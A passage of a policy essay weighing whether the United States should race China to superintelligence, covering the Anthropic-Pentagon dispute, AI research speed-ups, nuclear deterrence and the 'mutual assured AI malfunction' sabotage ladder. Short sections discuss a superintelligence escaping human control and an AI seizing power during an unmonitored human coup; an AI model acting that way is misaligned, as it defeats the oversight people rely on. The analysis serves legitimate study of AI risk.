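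This is appealing, but it doesn't deal with theft. If Chinese spies can copy an American model, American openness helps China as much as it helps American citizens. Some knowledge is also too dangerous to share with anybody, and the Bulletin article itself says that nobody should give an unverified stranger a tool that could help make a pathogen. The best answer to Katzke and Futerman is probably that a country can keep a model's weights secret while disclosing who controls the model, what it is for and what it may not do. Courts and legislative committees already handle classified material, but it is much less certain that they would be allowed to do so properly during a race, with officials insisting that every week counted.

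### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 tested some of these safeguards, although the AI involved was far short of superintelligence. Anthropic signed a contract with the US Department of Defense in 2024 and renewed it in 2025. According to ASIS International's *Legal Report*, the contract barred the use of the company's technology for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a memorandum on the terms of all the department's AI contracts. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions.

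On 4 March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred the department and its contractors from using Claude in their operations (Arms Control Association, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Hegseth also ordered military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, and Trump banned the company's products across the government. Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws.

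The courts disagreed about the designations. In San Francisco on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She wrote that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for punishing critics, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She also noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which would be odd if it suspected the company of sabotage. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

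The Pentagon has a serious argument. In a democracy, elected leaders and their appointees are supposed to decide how the armed forces operate, and nobody voted to let a software supplier overrule them. The appeals court took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. "Any lawful use" is also a real limit, because Congress can change what is lawful.

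The law on surveillance has gaps. Amodei argues that the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution. In the past nobody could have sorted through the recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out the loyalties of much of the population. Agencies can also buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it in bulk. Amodei is a party to the dispute, so he has reason to stress these gaps. But if he is right, a promise to obey the law still leaves room for much of what most people would call mass surveillance.

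Anthropic took the US defence department to court over a national security decision and won one of its two cases, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to trust the United States. It is hard to imagine DeepSeek doing the same in Beijing. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the case it lost, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

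Other parts are less encouraging. Lin's ruling came almost six months after the designation, and Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A smaller company might have given in. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported that a senior Pentagon official announced after the ruling that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk. The second designation remained in force, so this wasn't necessarily defiance. But the disputed limits, on surveillance and autonomous weapons, are close to the ones that would matter most if AI became much more powerful, and in this case they depended on one company's contract. All this happened without a war or an imminent superintelligence to justify emergency powers.

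### Elections, allies and everybody else

The dispute also shows how quickly a government's position can change. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's two limits in 2025 and rejected them in 2026, with no presidential election in between. Elections can bring larger changes, so other countries that rely on American restraint have to trust every future president as well as the current one. Amodei concedes that the safeguards against turning the army and intelligence services on the public are already eroding in some democracies.

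Defenders of democracy can fairly reply that this is how the system is supposed to work. American voters can replace a government if they dislike what it does with AI, while Chinese citizens can't. This reply holds as long as elections remain meaningful. If AI let a government stay in power regardless of the vote, a single bad administration could do permanent damage. America would then have lost the ability to correct its mistakes, which was what made it the safer choice.

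Foreigners have no vote in how the leading state is governed. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage in superintelligence could move the world from anarchy, in which no government stands above the others, to hierarchy, in which one does. Bengio, in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, warns that superintelligence could tip the balance towards a few companies, countries or individuals while greatly harming many others. If the United States led, those harmed could include its own allies.

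Allied governments' actions so far suggest that they will work with an American leader, but are little evidence of whether they would accept a dominant one. The European countries that joined Pax Silica, an American-led supply arrangement, while Washington was restricting access to the best models may have done so because they trusted the United States or, just as plausibly, because they feared being left out. A country could join for either reason without agreeing that Washington should decide how the world uses superintelligence.

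Amodei's coalition is the best available answer to the problem of consent, since countries would choose whether to join it, but it would still put pressure on those outside. He wants staying out to become "less and less attractive" and democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade" autocracies from within. Even if this is justified, it would not reassure Beijing, or a government unsure whether Washington would treat it as a democracy or an autocracy.

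### If nobody can control it

The builder's form of government would matter much less if nobody could control the AI. Rendall and colleagues write that a superintelligence that escapes human control "might itself become the hierarch". Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely AI is to escape control, but they point out that racing makes an escape more dangerous, because a system able to defeat any army could also defeat the country that built it.

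An advocate of American leadership can reply that control is a matter of degree. If careful work could prevent a disaster, it matters a great deal who does it, and a government that has to answer to courts, journalists and worried voters may be more careful than one that doesn't. That is plausible, but it is a claim about safety practice, so it needs evidence of what American developers and officials do when they are under pressure to hurry.

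Each of the two dangers can also make the other more likely. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that a person who used AI to seize power would make it much easier for the AI to seize power itself. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems with the takeover, and they could hardly ask other people to monitor those systems during it.

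## Whether being first would be decisive

The question of whom to trust with very powerful AI is most pressing if the first country to own it could dominate all the others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as dominance of this kind that lasts indefinitely, so winning one war or being ahead for a year would not be enough. A country would have to turn a temporary lead into control over its rivals before they built similar AI.

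Situational Awareness describes a path to dominance in which faster AI research leads to faster military and industrial research, and mass production and deployment of the results then allow the leading country to disarm even a nuclear power. A long delay at any of these steps would give other countries time to catch up.

### What a month of lead is worth

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index of AI capability. Since September 2024, the best score has risen at a roughly constant rate of 14 points a year. If the United States is seven months ahead of China, its lead is about 8 points (14 × 7/12). OpenAI's best model improved by about that much between the releases of GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro is clearly better, but it is hard to believe that an army using it would decisively defeat an army using GPT-5.

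Suppose that American AI becomes good enough to do most AI research, and that progress becomes five times as fast, or 70 points a year. Chinese developers continue at the old pace and reach the same threshold seven months later. By then the American models have gained another 41 points (70 × 7/12), roughly the difference between the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, which came out three years later. A one-month lead, which amounted to a little over 1 point before the speed-up, now amounts to nearly 6.

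The answer depends on the assumptions. If Chinese developers sped up at the same time as the Americans, perhaps because they had stolen the model doing the research, the gap would stay at 8 points, which they could cover in about six weeks. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. If progress hit a ceiling, the Chinese would reach it too, some months later. But if China never reached the threshold, the gap would grow by 56 points a year. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls this kind of turning point a "phase change", after which the leader might keep its advantage indefinitely.

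Index points measure performance on tests, and nobody knows how large a lead in points would be enough to win a war. Still, the example shows why the argument depends on how quickly recursive self-improvement speeds up progress. A seven-month lead remains a modest advantage if the speedup is gradual, but it could separate two very different generations of technology if the speedup is sharp.

Evidence of a sharp speed-up emerged in 2026. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Before June, AI agents in its research organisation had worked fewer total hours than the human staff. By mid-August, they were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work. OpenAI hopes to have an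 automated AI researcher by March 2028.

But OpenAI does not expect overall progress to keep pace with these figures. People still decide what to study and which results to pursue. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The agents' abilities are also very uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding in November that the agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

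This unevenness matters because the slowest part of research limits the whole. If AI did four-fifths of the work instantly and the remaining fifth took as long as before, research would go only five times as fast. A fivefold speed-up therefore requires AI to remove nearly every source of delay, including the wait for chips to run experiments. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks and says compute may limit progress more as other obstacles disappear.

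The index does not settle the matter. Progress sped up in 2024, from 6 points a year to 14 by one Epoch AI comparison and from about 8 to 15 by another. The second analysis links the timing to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and to more reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. People came up with both ideas, so the change shows that progress can accelerate quickly, but not that AI caused it to. From September 2024 to June 2026 the best score rose by 26 points, or about 15 a year, and it rose no faster in the last six months than before. AI was writing a growing share of the developers' code throughout, with no visible effect on the trend. This favours the gradual view, but only up to mid-2026. OpenAI's agents began to work more hours than its researchers only that summer, too late to affect those scores.

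### From a design to a working weapon

The political scientist James Fearon argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even very fast AI research produces only software and ideas. If AI produced a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work, people would still have to set up factories and production processes, and the armed forces would then have to make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones. The people involved want different things and keep information to themselves. More intelligence would help with some of this, but it would not resolve conflicts of interest, such as a general's unwillingness to give up his tanks.

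The policy researcher Govind Pimpale expects faster change. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build, even without better robots, because so much of the cost is office work. He looks at the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, sales and administration takes 21 to 22 per cent, and making the products and providing the launches takes the remaining 31 to 51 per cent.

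These figures alone do not add up to a tenfold saving. If AI did all the research and administration for free, the companies would still spend a third to a half of what they spend now, so rockets would become two to three times cheaper. Pimpale replies that the remaining costs would fall too, because most of the cost of components comes from design and testing. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. This is reasonable, but it requires suppliers to automate as well and physical testing to become much cheaper. A threefold saving seems more plausible and would still be a large military advantage.

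Production also takes time. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, part of America's next generation of nuclear forces, began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) uses this example to warn that the United States might be unable to fix its defences as quickly as an enemy's AI found weaknesses in them. The same delays would slow an attacker who needed new ships, satellites or missiles. Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories would multiply rapidly. They might, but ordinary factories would have to build the first of them, and China has more industrial robots than the United States. A country seven months behind in AI could easily catch up while the leader was still building its factories.

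The war that the United States and Israel fought against Iran in 2026 showed the problem on a small scale. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, cites the Pentagon's statement that it struck more than 2,000 targets in four days, with help from a targeting system that used Claude. He thinks press reports exaggerated AI's role. But to the extent AI did help, it also helped the United States use up certain weapons that will take many months to replace. And it offered no good way to respond when Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, mostly with threats and small numbers of drones and mines.

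Hacking is the main exception, because an attacker can use a new capability almost as soon as the model exists. Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. Ferguson calculates that the United States had such a model at least six months before China. In Aschenbrenner's quickest route to dominance, the first superintelligences might shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking alone, before anyone had built a robot army.

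Fearon accepts that AI able to disable an enemy's military networks while protecting its owner's could greatly strengthen an ordinary attack, at least for a short time, but he does not know whether this is realistic. The attacker would have to follow up with bombs or troops before the victim repaired its networks. Cyber weapons can also make both sides more cautious, since neither can be sure that its own systems will work when needed. An attacker would have to be very sure of success before attacking a country with nuclear weapons.

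### Whether AI could defeat nuclear weapons

A nuclear power can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, which was usually necessary before nuclear weapons. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy. The United States has thousands more warheads, but it can't safely invade North Korea and hasn't been able to make it give up its weapons.

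He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome may prevail over a stronger opponent. AI could make the United States much stronger in a conventional war without making it willing to risk losing Los Angeles to defend Taiwan.

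A country could escape this situation by destroying all of its enemy's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, or by stopping nearly every weapon the enemy launched. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to make either possible. A surprise attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of parts and people would have to work correctly the first time, without a realistic rehearsal. AI could run simulations, but a president would have no good way to tell whether the predicted odds were right.

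The other side could meanwhile make itself harder to attack by building decoys, cutting its control systems off from outside networks and moving its launchers at random. If AI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, the nuclear powers could put them in large lakes such as Superior and Baikal, out of reach of enemy ships. A country could also get around a missile shield. New missiles can change course unpredictably, and a bomb can be sent by undersea drone or smuggled in along drug-trafficking routes. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it is concerned about American missile defence.

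Fearon has no countermeasure for an AI that could control enemy leaders' minds, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be anyone's biggest problem. He also objects to assuming that AI could do anything physics allows. If a machine could do anything, he argues, racing to build it would make little sense, because no safeguard could make it safe even in the hands of one's own government. This is a good reply to people who cite unlimited AI as a reason for American leadership, but it doesn't show that AI's actual limits will be low enough to be reassuring.

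In reply to arguments like Fearon's, Pimpale argues that countermeasures have worked because they are cheaper than the weapons that would defeat them, and that a large AI lead could reverse this. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, missile defence is hopeless because the attacker can always build more missiles. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million for each missile, defence would become cheaper than attack. The leader could also afford satellites that detect submarines by radar and laser, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

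Pimpale's example, however, requires interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper, and he predicts only a tenfold saving. That would bring an interceptor down to the price of a missile, which would greatly help the defence but not give it a cost advantage. The lasers need clear weather, and Pimpale does not discuss smuggled bombs. But he does recognise that a countermeasure is useful only if a country can afford it and finish it in time, a point Fearon treats too lightly. Fearon does accept that AI might make existing nuclear forces more vulnerable before their owner could adapt them.

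*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, takes a position between the two. It argues that nuclear weapons mainly give a country time. A country with strong AI can use that time to develop new protections, while a country without it falls further behind until its weapons no longer protect it. The essay therefore concludes that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, that Russia is more vulnerable, and that the small nuclear powers would probably be much easier to disempower.

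The essay is also sceptical about each method of attack on its own. The United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to be reasonably sure of hitting a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile early in its flight, because it would not know where the missile would be launched. But a surprise attack and a missile shield could work together. China has roughly 600 warheads. An attack that destroyed 99 per cent of them would leave about six, which a shield too weak to stop all 600 might be able to intercept. If even one got through, the attacker could lose a city.

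A leader might avoid that gamble by pressing its rival slowly. It could make a series of demands, each too small to justify nuclear war, though nobody could be certain which demand would finally provoke one. It could also outgrow the rival's economy and wear it down, much as the cost of the arms race helped to weaken the Soviet Union. Slow pressure seems a more plausible use of a large lead than a surprise attack, but it would take years, and the leader would have to stay well ahead throughout.

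This weakens the claim that America must win because the winner will dominate. The winner looks most able to dominate countries with no serious AI of their own, and least able to dominate China. A rival strong enough to make the race close is probably also strong enough to keep its nuclear deterrent working. A sharp acceleration in AI progress could change that by opening a very large gap before China could respond, so even the nuclear part of the argument depends on how fast recursive self-improvement is.

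### The Gulf War and the atomic monopoly

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, including guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights.

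Technology only partly explains the lopsided result of the 1991 Gulf War. More than five weeks of bombing came before the ground war. Military analyst Stephen Biddle's 1996 article "Victory Misunderstood" argued that advanced weapons had such extreme effects only because Iraqi troops also made serious mistakes, which better-trained opponents could have avoided. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Despite his army's overwhelming defeat, Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years, partly because the coalition had set out only to free Kuwait.

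The comparison also assumes the sharp acceleration it is meant to illustrate. Aschenbrenner equates a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years. For three years to equal 30, AI would have to make military technology advance about ten times as fast as usual. At that rate, a seven-month lead would be worth about six years. The coalition had also had time to buy its weapons and practise with them, which a country with only new designs would not have had.

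America's monopoly of the atomic bomb, from August 1945 to August 1949, is a better test because one country did have an overwhelming weapon to itself. Ferguson thinks the world is entering a similar period with AI, though he admits the analogy is imperfect. The monopoly brought some benefits. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* credits the bomb with giving the United States unparalleled international influence, and American protection reassured western Europe.

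The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 did not let Washington dictate to Moscow. During those four years Stalin tightened communist control over eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, and the United States responded with an airlift. The two countries also failed to agree on international control of nuclear weapons, which *Are you really in a race?* attributes to both a lack of American interest and Stalin's distrust. After the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, the United States tried to preserve its advantage by building a much larger arsenal. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that much of that advantage had disappeared by the early 1960s. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even.

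An advocate of racing can object that the United States chose not to use its nuclear monopoly. Ferguson calls American self-restraint in the late 1940s striking, and a more ruthless government might have threatened to bomb Soviet cities until Moscow gave in. This is partly right, although the early arsenal was small and bombers would have had to fight to reach their targets. Superintelligence might also offer ways to coerce a rival without killing millions of people, which would make restraint harder. The history therefore doesn't rule out that a monopoly could be decisive, but it does show that having one for four years is not enough. Any lead the United States has over China today is far shorter than that.

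The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, quotes a report that makes a more extreme comparison, likening a country with the world's only superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztec empire. The Spaniards had steel and horses, but they also had thousands of indigenous allies, and smallpox killed many of their opponents. The comparison illustrates what a huge gap might feel like, but it is poor evidence that better technology is enough to win.

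### A race without a finish line

Many critics agree that AI will be extremely powerful but do not think the first country to reach some level of it will win. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that for the race to have a finish line, some level of AI would have to give its owner dominance even over a country with the level just below it. On one view they discuss, this is unlikely because military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, so an army with slightly worse AI and many more drones might do very well. They conclude that a decisive advantage may require a substantial lead, which would be hard to get, partly because rivals might turn to sabotage or attack.

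Others reach a similar view because of nuclear weapons. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy argued that a rival's ability to strike back significantly limits American influence over it. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) likewise treats the survival of deterrence, more than who builds AGI first, as the central question. None of these arguments depends on AI being a disappointment, since a country could use AI to cure cancer and double its economy and still be unable to dictate China's actions.

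The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers a broader reason to doubt that the inventor wins. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries have risen mainly by spreading general-purpose technologies, those useful across much of an economy, such as electricity and computers. Spreading them through many industries over decades mattered more than inventing them or dominating the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts more widely and overtook Britain as the leading economy. In the 1980s, Japan excelled in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. Japan never did, as American companies put computers to wider use.

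Ding thinks ordinary engineers explain much of this. A few brilliant inventors can create a new technology, but a country needs large numbers of competent people to adapt it to mines, banks and railways. On this view, a six-month lead in the best model matters less than how many firms can use a fairly good one. Ding is not sure that this favours China, despite its many robots and official adoption targets. He has argued elsewhere that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at developing them.

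Ding's history is a strong argument that the race has no finish line if AI behaves like earlier technologies, but AI may behave differently. A sufficiently capable AI might train its own operators and redesign the factories that use it, which earlier machines could not do, and could shorten decades of adoption to a few years. Ding also explains long-term economic leadership, which is different from the power to quickly disable an enemy's army. If AI progresses suddenly enough, the leading state might act before adoption had begun to matter.

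Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Kreps and colleagues, does not expect AGI before the 2030s and assumes that major economies and armed forces will then need more than a few years to integrate it. China might therefore choose to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach AGI first because it expects to make better use of the technology. Beijing would then have good reason to spy on American laboratories but much less reason to attack them.

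## What the state that is behind might do

A state that expects to copy the leader's advances quickly can wait. But if Beijing believes that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate all the others, waiting is far more dangerous, and stopping the winner becomes almost as valuable as winning. An argument that raises the perceived stakes in Washington therefore also gives Beijing a stronger reason to make sure that no country gains that dominance.

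### The choices open to a follower

The obvious response for the state that is behind is to speed up. With too few chips, China may be unable to close the gap quickly by spending more, and it may be tempted to save time by doing less safety work. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that officials who fear losing might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of their AI. When Manhattan Project scientists worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million.

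The state that is behind could steal a model's weights for less than it would cost to train its own, and it would not need the chips for a huge training run. Hendrycks and colleagues think an undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They consider it implausible that American laboratories could keep out a superpower's spies. Trying might take years and would drive away talent, since Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most of these companies.

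Tighter security at the laboratories, which Aschenbrenner recommends, would protect the American lead but also make it more frightening to China. Katzke and Futerman argue that China can keep up if its spying works, but may turn to force if it doesn't.

A follower could instead try to bargain, perhaps by offering to accept safety rules if the leader guarantees to leave its government alone. But the leader might not keep its word once it no longer needed to, which political scientists call a commitment problem. Aschenbrenner's proposal has this problem. He suggests that America stay out of China's internal affairs once America is clearly winning, but Beijing would have no way to enforce that promise.

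The remaining options are to sabotage the leader's project, threaten it or attack it.

### How defensive moves become threats

A *security dilemma* arises when one state's effort to make itself safer makes its rival less safe and prompts a response. Suppose the United States builds an enormous data centre, mainly to protect its computer networks and develop medicines. China can photograph the building by satellite but can't tell from the images what it is for. Beijing fears that it will be used against China and starts a secret project of its own. American spies find out, and Washington concludes that it was right to hurry, though both governments might have preferred that neither project be built.

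AI makes the dilemma worse because its capabilities are hard to measure. Governments can count bombers by satellite, but Rendall and colleagues point out that even the developers' own assessments of AI are imprecise. The two governments could therefore disagree about who is stronger, and both could enter a war expecting to win. One might also not know that the other had broken into its networks.

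American advocates of racing have also given Beijing reasons to worry. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI. Katzke and Futerman also cite Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991". The Chinese Communist Party remembers 1991 as the year the Soviet Communist Party lost power and the Soviet Union broke apart.

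### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and his co-authors, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, think fear could help keep the peace. If each country can wreck the other's attempt to dominate the world with AI, they reason, neither will try. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the threat of mutual assured destruction (MAD) that restrained the nuclear powers in the Cold War. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang was head of the data company Scale AI when they wrote.

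In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the state that is behind acts when its rival bids for a "strategic monopoly", an advantage so large that other states' nuclear weapons would no longer protect them. The most likely route to one is fully automated AI research. The paper describes 10,000 copies of a system that does research at 100 times human speed, and suggests that even a tenfold speed-up overall would fit a decade of progress into a year. The state that is behind has reason to stop this whether or not it expects the builders to keep control of the AI, because losing control would endanger everybody and keeping it would let the builders dictate to their rival.

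The rival's possible responses form a ladder:

1. Its spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model is disappointing.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power station, or delete its code.
4. The armed forces bomb the data centre or its power supply.
5. The state threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

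The second rung resembles Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, so the victim might not realise it had been attacked.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such threats should deter because AI projects are easier to damage than to protect. No existing defence can reliably protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and could bring the cost of the project to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. A government that expects to lose its investment before it pays off should not start. Hendrycks and colleagues see the resulting stalemate as temporary and hope that states will eventually agree to automate AI research slowly and under joint supervision.

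"Superintelligence Strategy" presents mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as a description and not a recommendation to attack, just as Cold War strategists could analyse mutual assured destruction (MAD) without wanting a nuclear war. But the comparison obscures an important difference, which is that MAIM requires a country to attack first, based on what it believes a rival's software is about to become, whereas under MAD it retaliates after its enemy has launched missiles.

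### Where the deterrent might fail

The trigger for an attack is hard to define. OpenAI's agents already do more work than its human researchers, though people still choose the projects. It is unclear whether a company in that position has begun a bid for dominance, or whether it would have if the agents did ten or a hundred times as much work as the staff. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a project might be attacked if any rival finds it too risky, so the most fearful government sets the limit. They propose that states explain in advance how they would escalate and agree to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. That would help, but the two are hard to tell apart because developers use the same kinds of chips to train a new model and to answer customers' questions.

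Outsiders would also struggle to tell when a project was approaching the limit. The world knows how much work OpenAI's agents do because OpenAI published the figures. The authors reply that espionage is fairly easy, and that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. To protect a laboratory's secrets, AI systems could read its code on site and report only whether it was following the rules. The authors call this speculative, and it would also require each country to trust the inspecting AI while both feared what the other's AI could do.

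Even a state that detected the project might be unable to destroy it. Bombing one giant data centre is much simpler than finding chips spread across dozens of sites, and destroying the chips would not destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere. Katzke and Futerman, who expect superintelligence projects to be easy to spot, concede that monitoring would become harder if developers could train models across many locations or with much less compute. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the AI inspectors they propose could deal with this too, which is probably their weakest reply.

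There is also the danger of a wider war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something seemingly harmless. *Against racing to AGI* also objects that if developers learned to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on missiles and be dangerously unstable. Models such as Claude Mythos Preview make such protection more plausible, since the country with the best AI can use it to find and repair flaws in its own software.

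Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop more ways of attacking AI projects through their computers, so that missiles are not needed. They would also put data centres far from cities. They want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, which helps deterrence, but they also praise attacks that leave few signs, which helps sabotage. It is difficult to have both, because a cyberattack that nobody notices cannot deter anyone, and a state that reveals how it would break in gives its rival a chance to fix the flaw.

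According to an essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, fear would have the opposite effect. If the winner takes everything, each side has an incentive to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before its rival can. This is a serious possibility, particularly if a government thinks it is only weeks from success and expects an attack at any moment.

There is also little evidence so far that MAIM is already in force. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that several companies were trying to build superintelligence. Since then OpenAI has publicly set a target date for an automated AI researcher, and no known Chinese attack has interrupted its work. Secret sabotage may have gone unnoticed, and Beijing may not believe that these projects will lead to dominance, but in either case the threat has not stopped the companies from trying to build superintelligence.

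*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM compelling but rejects a strategy based on threats of preventive war, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. RAND's Frelinger and Mueller (2026) put resilience first in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They advise the United States to prepare to withstand whatever AI its adversaries build, and to put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race. A country confident that it could survive coming second would have less reason to attack the leader.

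### Does racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the assumptions behind the case for racing also count against it. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. If China's leaders understand it, they should regard an American project as a threat to their state's survival and consider attacking it. In AI Frontiers, Katzke and Futerman describe a choice between permanent subordination and military action. They think China might try a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres, chip factories and laboratories, hoping to keep the attack too small to provoke full nuclear retaliation.

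They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. China might not have grasped the importance of superintelligence, but then the United States would have no rival. The United States might hide its project, but the electricity use and the movements of well-known researchers would probably reveal it. Or China might expect to win, and so have no reason to attack. That would require a very close race, which would leave the United States without the extra time for safety that leading was supposed to provide.

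The argument is strong against anyone who promises total dominance and expects the other side to do nothing. It also shows a tension in Aschenbrenner's plan, because a two-year lead would help safety most but also alarm Beijing most. However, it does not quite show that racing is self-defeating.

The first way out is less contradictory than Katzke and Futerman suggest. A country can hurry because it expects its rival to take advanced AI seriously only later, as Aschenbrenner expected in 2024. That strategy works best if its supporters keep quiet, but they have published essays about it.

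A bigger problem is that an attack takes much stronger beliefs to justify than racing does. Suppose Beijing sees a 10 per cent chance that an American project will lead to domination, thinks a strike would have an even chance of removing that danger, and considers nuclear war exactly as bad as being dominated. A strike then makes sense only if its chance of causing a nuclear war is below about 5 per cent. If Beijing were instead 90 per cent sure of being dominated, it could rationally accept a risk of up to about 82 per cent. Beijing would therefore have little reason to bomb American data centres over a 10 per cent chance of dominance, even though the same chance may be reason enough for Washington to build them, which American companies want to do anyway.

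Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, which would be just as bad. The United States then goes ahead. They answer that both countries would still prefer a world in which neither built it, so each should hold back if it could trust the other to do the same. This is a good argument for seeking an agreement that both sides can verify, but it gives the United States much less reason to stop alone.

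The argument also does not apply equally to everyone who wants America to lead. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the more common wish to keep a general technological advantage over China. Anthropic's proposal for a lead of 12 to 24 months falls between the two. China has little reason to risk a war over a lead that would bring only better products and stronger defences, but it would have more reason if the lead could become permanent, as Anthropic's talk of locking it in suggests.

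### When leaders might choose a preventive attack

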